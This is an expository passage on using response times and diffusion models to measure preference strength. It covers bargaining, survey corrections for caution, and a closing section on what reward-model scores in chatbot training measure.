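However strong a preference is, a person needs some time to see the options and press a key. As the drift rate rises, the decision time approaches zero and the response time approaches this fixed minimum. Response times therefore saturate too, though at stronger preferences than choice rates do.

We have to subtract the fixed part of the response time before applying the formula for *v*/*B*, and small errors in the fixed part matter most for strong preferences. Suppose Ana always picks *x* over *y* and *y* over disagreement, and takes 0.40 seconds on average for the first choice and 0.55 seconds for the second. If 0.30 seconds of each is fixed, her decision times are 0.10 and 0.25 seconds. Her mean choice is 1 in both cases, so the utility differences are in the ratio 10 to 4. Her gain from *y* is then 4/14, or 29 per cent, of her gain from *x*. This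 is less than a third, so *x* has the larger Nash product in the original bargain with Ben.

If we didn't subtract the fixed part, her gain from *y* would appear to be 42 per cent of her gain from *x*, and *y* would have the larger product. If we subtracted 0.25 seconds, the ratio would be exactly a third, and the two bargains would tie. An error of 0.05 seconds is therefore enough to put the result in doubt.

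In laboratory tasks, the non-decision time is usually a few hundred milliseconds, but on eBay it includes the hours before a seller sees an offer. Cotet and colleagues found that the standard diffusion model greatly underestimated the longest response times, and they had to let the non-decision time vary with the time of day to allow for sleep and work. For many sellers, the model fitted better still when the non-decision time could also depend on the offer, perhaps because sellers who struggle to decide are more likely to put the decision off. If so, the non-decision time also contains some information about preference strength, and researchers can't treat it as a constant to subtract.

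### When people are unsure what the options are worth

The diffusion model assumes that the boundary stays the same however long a person thinks. Fudenberg and colleagues studied a person for whom thinking longer gives better information but each second of delay is equally bad. They found that a constant boundary is best if she knows how much better one option is than the other, but not which is better. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, she treats this as bad luck and carries on as if she had just started.

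Most people don't know in advance how much they will prefer one option to the other. For them, balanced evidence after a long time suggests that the two options are about equally good, so more thinking isn't worth the cost. The best boundary then shrinks towards zero. Fudenberg and colleagues show that after a long time it is approximately

1 / [2*c*(1/*s*² + *t*/*α*²)],

where *c* is the cost of thinking per unit of time, *s*² is the variance of the person's initial beliefs about each option's utility, and *α* is the noisiness of her evidence. In data from earlier choice experiments, this boundary described more of the participants than a constant boundary did.

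A shrinking boundary distorts the simple formula's estimates. Dividing the mean choice by the mean decision time gives the drift rate divided by an average of the boundary heights at which the person stopped. People take longer when their preference is weak, so they tend to stop at a lower boundary. If the average height is 0.8 for the weak preference in the earlier table and 1 for the strong one, the formula gives 0.63 and 2. The strong preference then appears 3.2 times as strong as the weak one, when it is actually four times as strong.

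The boundary also depends on how uncertain the person was initially. Fudenberg and colleagues compare a choice between two houses with a choice between two lunches that has the same utility difference. They expect the person to take longer over the houses, because she knows less in advance about how much she will like each one and so has more to gain from thinking. An observer who compared the two response times would wrongly conclude that her preference between the houses was weaker.

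A person choosing between two options may know much more about one than the other. In the model of *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019), she first learns only about the option she is less sure of, and her early choices are still at least as accurate as her late ones.

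## What response times reveal without a model of the noise

The diffusion model turns response times into utility differences, but its estimates depend on details such as the shape of the boundary. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show how much response times reveal under weaker assumptions. In their framework, each time a person chooses between two options, she has a momentary utility difference, which is the true difference plus noise that averages zero. Its sign determines her choice, and its size determines her response time through the chronometric function, which can have almost any decreasing shape. Their three theorems make increasingly strong assumptions about the noise.

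| Assumption about the noise | What choices alone reveal | What choices and response times reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Any shape | Nothing | Which of two options has the higher utility, in some cases |
| Symmetric for every pair | Which of two compared options has the higher utility | Also the order of options compared only with a third |
| Fechnerian: symmetric and the same for every pair | Also the order of options compared only with a third | Also exact choice rates for new pairs |

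### Which of two options is better

Whatever the shape of the noise, *x* has at least as high a utility as *y* if, by every point in time, the person is at least as likely to have chosen *x* as *y*. Suppose she picks *x* 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent of those choices take less than a second. She then chooses *x* within a second on 18 per cent of all occasions. She chooses *y* on the other 40 per cent, so the condition holds at one second if at most 45 per cent of those choices take less than a second, because 45 per cent of 40 per cent is also 18 per cent. The condition must also hold at every other time.

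The proof doesn't use the shape of the chronometric function:

1. A choice that takes less than *t* seconds means that the momentary difference was larger than some size *v*. The function determines which *v* belongs to which *t*.
2. If the condition holds at every *t*, then for every *v*, a lead of more than *v* is at least as likely for *x* as for *y*.
3. The mean difference is *x*'s average lead minus *y*'s average lead, counting a lead as zero when the other option is ahead. Each average is the sum, over all sizes *v*, of the probabilities in step 2. The mean therefore can't be negative.

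The function has to be the same for both answers, so that equally fast choices of *x* and *y* reflect equally large differences.

Sometimes the condition fails for both options, so it can't show which has the higher mean utility. In an earlier example, *x* was ahead by 1 on 60 per cent of occasions and behind by 2 on the rest, so *y* had the higher mean. All the choices of *y* would come before any choice of *x*, so the condition would fail for *x*. It would also fail for *y*, because *x* is chosen more often overall. This is the right result, since the data would look the same if *x* were behind by only 1.2 on the remaining occasions, and then *x* would have the higher mean.

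Given enough data, the better option always meets the condition if the noise is symmetric, as in the logit model, or if choices follow the diffusion model with constant or shrinking boundaries. Benkert and colleagues report that slightly more than 60 per cent of the inconsistent choices in Clithero's comparisons of snacks with a 3 Musketeers bar met the condition. The others may involve asymmetric noise, but with only ten answers per snack, a single fast choice of the less popular option can also break the condition.

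Response times can also show whether a cycle in someone's choices is due to noise. Suppose a person usually picks *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. Lopsided noise could produce one of these three majorities, but if the timing condition strictly confirms all three, no ranking fits her choices, whatever the noise. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* used response times and choice frequencies in two data sets to separate preferences from noise, and found that a substantial proportion of transitivity violations were genuine. Preferences like these can't be represented by the utilities that a bargaining rule needs. Benkert and colleagues also cite work on gambles by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, which concluded that two well-known violations of expected utility theory reflect preferences rather than noise.

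### Ranking options through a third

Suppose a person usually prefers both *x* and *y* to *z*, but nobody has seen her choose between *x* and *y*. If she picks *x* over *z* quickly and *y* over *z* slowly, she probably prefers *x* to *y*. But her response times vary, so we need to know which ones to compare.

If the noise is symmetric, the momentary utility difference between *x* and *z* is above its mean on half of all occasions. For a person who picks *x* over *z* 80 per cent of the time, those occasions produce the fastest 50/80, or 62.5 per cent, of her choices of *x*. The response time at the 62.5th percentile, counting from the fastest, therefore corresponds to the mean difference. At a choice rate of 60 per cent, the relevant percentile is the 83rd. When two options are each compared with *z*, the one with the shorter response time at its percentile has the higher utility.

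The 2018 version of the paper by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used the 25th percentile at a choice rate of 80 per cent and the 67th at 60 per cent. By symmetry, the momentary difference is above twice its mean as often as it is below zero. At a choice rate of 80 per cent, it is above twice its mean on 20 per cent of occasions, or a quarter of the choices of *x*. The 25th percentile therefore gives the time that corresponds to twice the mean difference, and in theory it ranks the options as well as the later version's percentile does. The later version is more practical when choices are nearly unanimous, because its percentile approaches the median while the earlier one approaches the single fastest answer.

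Ranking preferences by strength using mean response times can give the wrong order. The table shows three options, *w*, *x* and *y*, that a person compares with *z*. Her response time is 0.3 + 1/(1 + |*d*|) seconds, where *d* is the momentary difference in value between the option and *z*. Noise makes *d* vary uniformly within 5 units of its mean for *w*, 1 unit for *x* and 2 units for *y*.

| Option | Mean utility above *z* | Chosen over *z* | Mean time when chosen | Time at the 62.5th or 83rd percentile |
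|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | 1.0 | 60% | 0.62 s | 0.80 s |
| *x* | 0.6 | 80% | 0.90 s | 0.93 s |
| *y* | 0.4 | 60% | 0.81 s | 1.01 s |

Only the percentiles give the correct order. Choice rates put *x* first, although *w* is better. Mean times put *y* ahead of *x*, because noisier comparisons more often produce large momentary differences, and therefore very fast choices.

Allowing different noise for each pair only partly solves the problem with easy comparisons. Low noise could explain why Savage's boy always takes the better bicycle even if he hardly cares about the difference, but then all his momentary differences would be small and he should choose slowly. If he chooses at once, the theorem implies that the difference is large. Benkert and colleagues therefore let the chronometric function vary between pairs. An observer who knows how much faster people answer the easier question can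 correct for the difference in speed. Without that knowledge, the observer can rank two options only when the gap between their percentile times is large.

### Predictions about snacks and gambles

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested the percentile method on Clithero's data. For each person, they ranked the snacks using only the choices between each snack and the reference bar, and then predicted the person's choices between the snacks. About 80 per cent of the predictions were correct, compared with about 74 per cent for a logit model.

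Some of these predictions don't need response times, because transitivity is enough when a person prefers one snack to the bar and the bar to another snack. Benkert and colleagues found that the method was right about 65 per cent of the time on pairs for which transitivity makes no prediction. Its accuracy on these pairs rose towards 100 per cent as the gap between the percentile times grew. They take this as a sign that the chronometric function varies between pairs. But a large gap also suggests a large utility difference, which would make the choice easier to predict even if the function were the same for every pair.

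In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani applied the percentile method to two data sets on gambles. It correctly predicted 76 per cent of new choices in the first and 72 per cent in the second, while none of the standard models they tried exceeded 60 per cent in the first or 59 per cent in the second. The standard models can make predictions about any gamble because they assume a particular utility curve for money and a particular kind of noise. The percentile method can rank only gambles that people have repeatedly compared with the same reference.

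### Exact choice rates for new pairs

With Fechnerian noise, response times can replace the link function. Suppose a person picks *x* over *z* 80 per cent of the time and *y* over *z* 60 per cent, and the 83rd percentile of her times for choosing *y* over *z* is one second. One second then corresponds to *y*'s mean lead over *z*. Whenever she picks *x* over *z* in less than a second, *x*'s momentary lead over *z* is larger than *y*'s mean lead. Since the noise is the same for every pair, this happens as often as she would pick *x* over *y*. If 90 per cent of her choices of *x* over *z* take less than a second, she should pick *x* over *y* 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of the time.

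The Bradley–Terry formula predicts 73 per cent from the choice rates alone. If only 80 per cent of her choices of *x* over *z* took less than a second, the timing method would predict 64 per cent, but the Bradley–Terry formula would still predict 73 per cent.

These predictions are a step towards cardinal utility because they rank utility differences, even for pairs nobody has compared. Debreu's halving procedure could then turn this ranking into ratios, given a rich enough set of options. The Fechnerian assumption is again the weak point. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used this method to predict choice frequencies for the gambles, it no longer outperformed the standard models, although none of them beat it in both data sets.

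### Which conclusions survive an unknown chronometric function

Benkert and colleagues derive these rankings from one general result. Let *c* be the chronometric function, and let *c*⁻¹(*t*) be the size of the utility difference that takes *t* seconds. If *c* is the same for both answers, then

*P*(choosing *x* within *t* seconds) = *P*(utility difference in favour of *x* ≥ *c*⁻¹(*t*)).

Response data give us the left-hand side. The right-hand side combines two unknowns, the distribution of utility differences and the chronometric function *c*, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. If we knew *c*, we could recover the whole distribution. If we don't, we can choose one plausible function, calculate the distribution it implies and check whether a conclusion holds for that distribution. Choosing another function stretches or compresses the utility scale. If the conclusion holds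 under every such change that the assumptions allow, it is true whichever function is correct.

Benkert and colleagues note that measurement theory also classifies properties by the changes they survive, as does work on comparing utilities between people.

| Conclusion | What one must assume about the chronometric function |
|---|---|
| *x* has a higher mean utility than *y*, by the timing condition | It is the same for both answers |
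| The median lead over *z* is larger for *x* than for *y* | It is the same for both pairs |
| One mean difference is twice as large as another | Its shape is known, apart from the unit of utility |
| Ana's median difference is larger than Ben's | It is the same for both people, or the relation between their functions is known |

To compare Nash products, we need the ratio in the third row. Suppose Ana's percentile times are 0.80 seconds for choosing *y* over disagreement and 0.52 seconds for choosing *x* over disagreement. With the function 0.3 + 1/(1 + |*d*|), her gain from *y* is 28 per cent of her gain from *x*, so *x* has the larger product in the original bargain with Ben. With 0.3 + 1/(1 + |*d*|)² instead, her gain from *y* is 37 per cent of her gain from *x*, and *y* has the larger product. Under both functions, she prefers *x* to *y*. To choose between *x* and *y* by their Nash products,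 we would have to know the function's shape or infer it from stronger assumptions about the noise, such as the Fechnerian one.

Comparing people by their response times raises the same problem that the noise scale raised for choice rates. With the first function, a response time of 0.8 seconds implies a difference of 1. But if Ben's function is 0.3 + 1/(1 + |*d*|/4), the same time implies a difference of 4. The factor of 4 can't be inferred from his choices and times, because they stay the same if all his momentary utility differences are multiplied by 4 and his function is stretched to match. The factor doesn't affect the Nash product, but it does affect a sum of utilities.

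Response times can also help compare the total utility of two options for a group, if the same function relates strength of preference to response time for everyone. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that their first theorem also applies when many people each choose once. If, by every point in time, at least as many people have chosen *x* as *y*, then *x* has at least as high a total utility. A minority who strongly prefer *y* would answer quickly and break this condition, so a bare majority for *x* would not be enough to show that *x* has at least as high a total utility. The function can differ between people, but only if the differences are independent of their preferences. If those who prefer *y* also read slowly, their preferences will look weaker than they are.

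### Defaults, dilemmas and happiness

Surveys usually ask each person a question only once, so researchers have to compare response times across people. To correct for differences in general speed, Benkert and colleagues divide each response time by a baseline for the same person, such as the time that person took to state their marital status. Someone who takes twice as long over every question then counts as no slower than anyone else.

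In one test, Benkert and colleagues estimated what people would choose without a default. Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech had asked roughly 600 people whether they intended to get a COVID-19 vaccine. The form preselected an appointment for some people, no appointment for others and neither option for the rest. Benkert and colleagues assume that both defaults shift a truly indifferent person's utility difference by the same amount in opposite directions. She would therefore accept either default equally fast, which lets them locate her among the responses.

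| | Share declining the vaccine |
|---|---|
| Default of no appointment | 34.2% |
| Default of an appointment | 30.3% |
| No default | 33.5% |
| Estimate from response times | 33.8% |
| Average of the two defaults | 32.3% |
| Method of Goldin and Reck | 31.5% |

Goldin and Reck's method ignores response times and assumes that some people always follow the default while others always follow their preferences. The estimate from response times is the closest to the share without a default, but the test is weak because all three estimates are within two percentage points of that share. With about 200 people in each group, chance could easily move any of the observed shares by three points. When Benkert and colleagues resampled the two default groups, response times gave the best estimate in 55 per cent of the samples.

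Another test used the trolley problem. In data from Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues, 84 per cent of people said it was acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but only 43 per cent said it was acceptable to push a man onto the tracks to save the five. Benkert and colleagues reasoned that people who approved of the diversion slowly should be closest to changing their answer. They used this to predict which of two groups, such as women or men, would be the one whose answers differed more between the two cases. They made predictions for seven of nine comparisons, and all seven were correct. This is weaker evidence than seven independent successes would be, because all the comparisons divide the same sample.

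The happiness test is closest to the question of adding up utilities. Liu and Netzer asked 3,743 people online whether they were "rather happy" or "rather unhappy". The share of people who answered "rather happy" rose with income, but less between the middle and high income groups than between the low and middle ones. This doesn't prove that extra income adds less and less to average happiness, because the rich might include a few extremely happy people, and a choice between two answers wouldn't show how happy they are.

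But extremely happy people should answer quickly. In their 2023 study, Liu and Netzer used response times to check whether one income group was happier than another at every point of the distribution. The data were consistent with the middle group being happier than the low group in this sense, but not with the high group being happier than the middle group. Benkert and colleagues later compared the middle group with mixtures of the low and high groups. They could not reject the hypothesis that extra income adds less happiness at higher incomes, whatever the weights in the mixture. They clearly rejected the opposite hypothesis. The test covers only three broad income bands and doesn't control for other differences between the groups.

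If the result holds up, it supports giving a poor person's dollar more weight than a rich person's. But the test assumes that, after the correction for general speed, rich and poor people have the same chronometric function. If equally fast answers reflect stronger feelings in one income group than in another, the comparison of their happiness is wrong, and we couldn't detect the error from response times alone.

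## Cautious and hasty respondents

People who answer equally fast may not feel equally strongly, because some people gather more evidence than others before answering. In the diffusion model, these more cautious people have a higher boundary *B*. Suppose Clara and Dan both prefer tea to coffee with a drift rate of 1, but Clara's boundary is 1 and Dan's is 2.

| | Boundary | Rate of choosing tea | Mean decision time | Log-odds | Mean choice / mean time |
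|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s | 2 | 1 |
| Dan | 2 | 98% | 1.93 s | 4 | 0.5 |

Dan and Clara have the same drift rate and differ only in that Dan is more careful. His caution makes his preference appear half as strong as Clara's when judged by the last column, and twice as strong when judged by the log-odds.

### Separating caution from drift

The two errors go in opposite directions, so combining the measures can remove them. Let *L* be the log-odds and *R* the mean choice divided by the mean decision time. The diffusion model gives *L* = 2*Bv* and *R* = *v*/*B*.

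1. Multiplying the two gives *LR* = 2*v*², so *v* = √(*LR*/2).
2. Dividing the first by the second gives *L*/*R* = 2*B*², so *B* = √(*L*/(2*R*)).

For Clara, *L* is 2 and *R* is 1, so her drift rate and her boundary are both 1. For Dan, *L* is 4 and *R* is 0.5, which gives a drift rate of 1 and a boundary of 2.

The correction also helps when one person takes more care over some questions than others. Suppose Ana's drift rate is 0.5 when she chooses *y* over disagreement and 1 when she chooses *x* over disagreement. Her gain from *y* is half her gain from *x*, and *y* has the larger Nash product in the original bargain with Ben. But if her boundary is 1 for the first question and 2 for the second, her log-odds are 1 and 4. Judged by log-odds alone, her gain from *y* looks like a quarter of her gain from *x*, so *x* appears to have the larger product. Judged by *R* alone, the two gains look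 equal, and only the combined formula gives the correct ratio of one half.

The formula requires repeated answers to the same question, including some inconsistent ones. If Dan always picks tea, his estimated log-odds are infinite. The spread of his response times can then replace his choice rate. When choices are nearly unanimous, decision times have a mean of about *B*/*v* and a variance of about *B*/*v*³, so the mean divided by the variance is about *v*². However, a few very slow answers can dominate the variance, so one distraction may make a preference look much weaker than it is.

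### What the drift rate leaves out

Correcting for caution doesn't give Clara and Dan a shared unit of utility. We can write the drift rate as

*v* = *k*[*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)] / *s*,

where *k* is a person's sensitivity, or how much evidence per second she gets from each unit of utility, and *s* is the noise in her evidence. If Dan's utility difference is four times Clara's but his evidence is also four times as noisy, both have a drift rate of 1. If we measure their boundaries in units of their own noise, as the formulas do, all their choices and times can be the same.

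Drift rates differ between people even when everyone sees the same stimulus. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* calls these differences processing efficiency, and notes that most researchers who study individual differences want to measure them. They confound measurements of preference strength, because a person who processes information efficiently will seem to have stronger preferences.

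The noise scale that divides utility differences in the Bradley–Terry model equals *s*/(2*Bk*) in the diffusion model, so it is smaller for people who are more cautious, more sensitive or less noisy. The correction removes only the effect of caution. If we added up drift rates instead of log-odds, Dan's carefulness would no longer double his influence on the total, but a quick thinker would still count for more than a slow one.

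### How much caution varies

Most of the evidence on caution comes from tasks with right answers, such as naming the colour a word is printed in. *The diffusion model visualizer* describes two experiments in which instructions changed people's caution. Ratcliff and Rouder told people to be either as fast or as accurate as possible, and estimated markedly different boundaries under the two instructions. Voss and colleagues found significantly higher boundaries when they told people to work especially carefully. Two surveys could therefore find different strengths of preference just because one asks people to take their time.

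People also differ in caution under the same instructions. Hedge, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *Self-reported impulsivity does not predict response caution*, report that people who are cautious in one task tend to be cautious in another, with an average correlation of 0.54. When people repeated tasks four weeks later, the agreement between their two boundary estimates ranged from 0.39 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Caution in a different task thus predicts a person's caution about as well as caution in the same task a month earlier. In *Developmental Trajectory of Anticipation*, 90 per cent of adults and about 70 per cent of children and adolescents kept to the same fast or slow strategy across four tasks.

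Asking people how impulsive they are doesn't seem to help identify hasty respondents. Hedge and colleagues compared boundaries with five scales of self-reported impulsivity in data from 296 people and found average correlations between −0.02 and −0.04. Their data rule out a correlation stronger than about −0.13.

Older adults are usually more cautious than younger ones, though not in every study. We would therefore tend to give their preferences too little weight if we used raw response times, and too much if we used choice rates. Caution may also be less consistent across tasks in old age. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty of establishing attentional control as a psychometric construct* found that caution was related across tasks in nearly all of its data sets, but not in the one that included older adults.

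Rewards and practice also affect caution. In *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, people had to wait a long time after each mistake, which made it worthwhile to be careful. They were still too cautious at first, but in the second half of the experiment their average caution was close to the level that earned the most. Individuals varied widely, and as many were too hasty as too cautious. If people become less cautious during a survey, their later preferences will look stronger when judged by response times and weaker when judged by choice rates. Randomising the question order prevents this from favouring any particular option.

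Caution can also depend on what people are looking at. *The face value of feedback*, a study of how people respond to moving faces, estimated a boundary 0.22 lower on the model's scale when the face smiled than when it frowned, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.38. If people are similarly less cautious when a question is pleasant, caution won't cancel out of the ratios of one person's utility differences.

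A time limit should make everyone hastier, but Konovalov and Krajbich warn that a very strict one may weaken the link between preference strength and response time. It also removes the slowest answers, which tend to come from people who are nearly indifferent. This hardly mattered in the data sets they analysed, where people missed a 3-second limit in 2.6 per cent of choices and a 10-second limit in only four of 3,600.

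Differences in caution can hide a real relationship, as *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* suggests. Under this rule, a person's slowest responses are the best guide to her mental ability. The study found evidence against the rule in raw response times, although people with better working memory had higher drift rates. This may be because careful people score better on the memory test but also respond more slowly. Preferences could show the same pattern if people who care more about a question also think about it longer.

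### Reading, guessing and leaning towards one answer

The fixed part of a response time also differs between people, since some read and press keys faster than others. Suppose Clara takes half a second longer to read than a researcher assumes. Her decision time then appears to be 1.26 seconds instead of 0.76. Her estimated drift rate falls from 1 to 0.78 and her estimated boundary rises to 1.29, so she looks both less interested in tea and more cautious than she is.

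People spend more of their response time reading when the options are long texts. Kaufmann and colleagues examined how long 227 annotators took to compare chatbot answers. For a typical annotator, the correlation between time and text length was 0.47. The correlation between time and how much annotators agreed, which served as a substitute for preference strength, was −0.05 across all annotators and −0.08 within a typical annotator. The within-annotator correlation weakened to −0.05 when only texts of similar length were compared, probably because annotators also agreed slightly less about longer texts. These annotators also had to rate and justify their choices, so the results may not apply to simpler tasks, but they show that the time taken to complete a long annotation form is a poor measure of preference strength.

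Some people guess quickly to get through a survey. If a researcher has only one answer from each person, a quick guess looks like a strong preference. With repeated answers, guessing can make a preference look weaker. If Clara and Dan both guess a tenth of the time, and guesses take no decision time, the formula gives drift rates of 0.92 for Clara and 0.81 for Dan. Dan's estimate falls more because his few inconsistent answers have a larger effect on his log-odds.

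A person may also lean towards one answer before considering the options, for example because it is always on the left. In the diffusion model, her evidence then starts closer to that answer's boundary. Suppose someone is indifferent, with a drift rate of 0 and boundaries at 1 and −1, but starts at 0.5. She picks the favoured answer 75 per cent of the time and takes 0.75 seconds on average, so the formula gives a drift rate of 0.6 even though she has no preference.

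Comparing the response times for the two answers can reveal the bias. She takes 0.58 seconds on average to choose the favoured answer and 1.25 seconds to choose the other, whereas without a bias the two averages would be equal. *Task Switching* notes that studies of individual differences often leave the starting point out of the model. Randomising the positions of the options helps with a bias towards the left, but not with a bias towards, say, the safer option.

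### Correcting for differences between people

Researchers can deal with these differences in several ways, which vary in how much extra data they need and whether they allow comparisons between people.

| Correction | What it assumes | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the time taken over a baseline question | A slow person is slower by the same factor on every question | One extra timed answer per person |
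| Estimating caution from questions with known answers | People are equally cautious about preferences, and their fixed time is the same | Many extra answers per person, often hundreds |
| Ranking times only within a person | Each person's speed and caution are the same for all her questions | A few timed answers per person |
| Hierarchical diffusion model | Caution and the other parameters follow an assumed distribution across people | Many people, with several comparable choices each |
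| Excluding people or answers | Careless answers look different from strong preferences | Response times, and preferably check questions |

The simplest correction is to divide response times by a baseline, as Benkert and colleagues did with the time people took to state their marital status. In the diffusion model, though, caution slows a person by a larger factor when the preference is weaker. Doubling the boundary doubles the decision time when a choice is very easy, but multiplies it by 2.5 at a drift rate of 1 and by 4 when the person is indifferent. If Dan takes twice as long as Clara to state his marital status, halving his other times still leaves him 27 per cent slower than her in choosing tea. The correction removes most of the error here, but would remove less if the preference were weaker.

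Researchers can estimate each person's boundary and fixed time directly by asking enough questions with known answers, such as which of two lines is longer. The correlation of 0.54 between tasks suggests this would help but leave a good deal of error, especially if the preference questions come weeks later. People may also be more careful when they know an answer can be wrong.

Such questions would provide the missing shared unit only if someone who is twice as good at comparing lines were also twice as good at comparing drinks, and there is little reason to believe this. Two lines differ by the same amount for everyone, so if Dan's drift rate for lines is half of Clara's, his sensitivity divided by his noise must also be half of hers. Doubling his drift rates for preferences would assume that the same ratio holds for drinks. Hedge and colleagues report that even between similar tasks, measures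 of how well people ignore distracting information had an average correlation of only 0.04. These measures aren't the same as overall drift, but they show that a skill in one task may not carry over to another.

Ranking response times within each person avoids comparing a fast reader with a slow one. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated choices and times with the diffusion model and gave each group of comparisons its own speed, as if each group came from a different annotator. The correlation between true and estimated utility differences was 0.56 when they ranked times within groups, 0.50 when they ignored the times and 0.33 when they ranked all the times together. Using response times without allowing for personal speed was worse than not using them. The size of this effect depends on the differences in speed that they built into the simulation. Ranking within a person also doesn't show whose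 preference is stronger, so it may help with a Nash product but can't help with a sum.

A hierarchical model estimates everyone's parameters together and pulls each person's estimates towards the group average, more strongly for people who have given fewer answers. This is a compromise between Konovalov and Krajbich's two diffusion fits, one of which gave everyone the same caution while the other failed for some people. They attribute those failures mainly to a lack of data, since one task had only 48 choices from which to estimate four parameters per person. Under the compromise, the drift rates still partly reflect caution. If the model moves Clara's and Dan's boundaries halfway to an average of 1.5, their log-odds imply drift rates of 0.8 for Clara and 1.14 for Dan, so Dan still appears to care over 40 per cent more.

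Exclusion rules help remove careless respondents, but they can also remove the people with the strongest preferences. Konovalov and Krajbich excluded someone who chose the immediate $25 in every question, and a few people whose estimates were far from the average. This was reasonable for their purpose, because a discount rate can't be estimated precisely from choices that never vary. But the person who always chose the $25 may have been the most impatient, and a sum of utilities should include such people.

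Dropping very fast answers has the same drawback, since a fast answer may be a guess or reflect a strong preference. Researchers can use check questions with obvious answers to tell the two apart, but these mostly catch people who guess all the time. Someone who guesses on every question has about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten two-option checks right, compared with a 60 per cent chance for someone who guesses a tenth of the time.

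### Faking a strong preference

All these corrections assume that people don't try to influence the result through their timing. In Konovalov and Krajbich's bargaining experiments, buyers had a reason to do so, because a slow rejection suggested that they valued the good, and the seller could then make a second offer.

Konovalov (2019), in *Response Times in Bargaining*, describes a three-part design. The first part tested whether buyers' response times revealed their values, and the second tested whether sellers could use this to get more of the surplus. In the third, buyers chose between offers sellers had made in the second, which showed whether they preferred the offers made to fast responders. This tested whether buyers understood the incentive, even if they would find it hard to act fast themselves. Konovalov and Krajbich conclude that people manipulate their timing under some conditions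 but not others.

On eBay, people's response times seem to reveal a lot about their preferences, even with their own money at stake. Cotet and colleagues found that buyers' response times depended on the offer in much the same way as sellers' did. But probably few of these buyers and sellers expected anyone to study their response times, and people who knew a mediator was doing so would have more reason to be careful. In the University of Birmingham's *Taking time to seal a deal reveals insights into online buyers and sellers*, Krajbich suggests that an employer could hide its interest in a candidate by announcing in advance when it will decide. A mediator could make everyone wait for a fixed time before answering, but would then lose the information in their response times.

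If the mediator corrects for caution, Dan cannot fake a strong preference just by hurrying. If he lowers his boundary from 2 to 0.5, his mean decision time falls to 0.23 seconds, but he picks tea only 73 per cent of the time, so the formula still gives a drift rate of 1. He can fake a stronger preference by deciding beforehand to pick tea and pressing the key as soon as he sees it. If he keeps his choice rate of 98 per cent and cuts his decision time to 0.2 seconds, his estimated drift rate is 3.1.

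Under the Nash product, Dan would gain nothing by exaggerating all his preferences equally, so he would have to exaggerate some more than others. Suppose Ana wants *x* in her bargain with Ben. Her drift rate is 1 both for *y* over disagreement and for *x* over *y*, and her boundary is 1. Her gain from *y* is half her gain from *x*, so *y* should win. If she waits an extra 2.5 seconds whenever she chooses between *y* and disagreement, her estimated drift rate for that question falls to 0.48. Her gain from *y* then appears to be slightly less than a third of her gain from *x*, and *x* wins.

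A mediator could catch her by checking how much her times vary. A preference as weak as the one she is faking should produce decision times with a standard deviation of about 2.5 seconds. Adding the same pause to every answer leaves her standard deviation at 0.6 seconds, so to avoid detection she would also have to vary her pauses.

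## What the score of a trained reward model measures

Developers who train chatbots rarely have data on repeated choices or response times. They usually have one label for each pair of responses, and they train a reward model on these labels to score responses. Whether the gap between two scores measures the strength of a preference depends on how training produces the gap.

### From labels to scores

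Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers first train a language model to imitate good human-written answers, then have annotators compare pairs of responses. In one pair about who is president of South Africa, the annotator preferred a response that names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source over one that just names Jacob Zuma. To build the reward model, developers take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number.

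If the preferred response scores higher by *g*, the loss for that pair is ln(1 + e^(−*g*)), the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the label. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores higher by 1, 0.13 if it scores higher by 2, and 2.13 if it scores lower by 2. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss across all pairs. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier version.

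Fitting a separate score to every option works well when each option appears in many comparisons. By the time of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of competing language models, had collected over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. But a response in a preference dataset usually appears in only one comparison, so 100,000 responses give about 50,000 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each of *N* responses takes on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons, which is over a million for 100,000 responses.

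The network avoids this problem by using what it learns from one pair to score others. In the simplest version, a score is a weighted sum of features of the text. Liu and colleagues show that fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. If annotators choose the response that cites a source in 73 per cent of the pairs that differ only in this way, citing a source gets a weight of 1. If they choose a response with the correct dose of a medicine over one with a wrong dose 88 per cent of the time, correctness gets a weight of 2. A response with both advantages scores 3 more than one with neither, even if nobody has compared two such responses.

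The gap between two responses' scores measures how predictable the label is, judging by other pairs that differ in similar ways. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* gives one set of assumptions that would justify the Bradley-Terry formula. Each annotator's answer depends on the true quality of the two responses plus her personal biases, and she would give the same answer every time. The biases vary between annotators in a way that makes the choice rates follow the logistic curve. A gap of 2 then means that about 88 out of 100 annotators would choose the better response, though each may be completely sure of her choice. The gap reflects the average strength of preference only if the biases vary equally widely for every pair, but annotators probably agree more about spelling than about politics, however much they care about either.

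### What the loss leaves open

If every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, adding a constant, such as 5, to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the loss. A medical answer that scores 7 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 3, and a score of zero doesn't correspond to any particular quality. These constants cancel when developers compare two language models on the same prompts, but not when they apply one cut-off to all prompts, for example by discarding every response that scores below 2. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would help to determine the constants.

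The same problem affects any feature that never differs within a pair. If both responses are always in the language of the prompt, the labels contain no information about whether people prefer answers in English or French. The network will still score a French answer to an English question, but the score depends on how the network happens to generalise.

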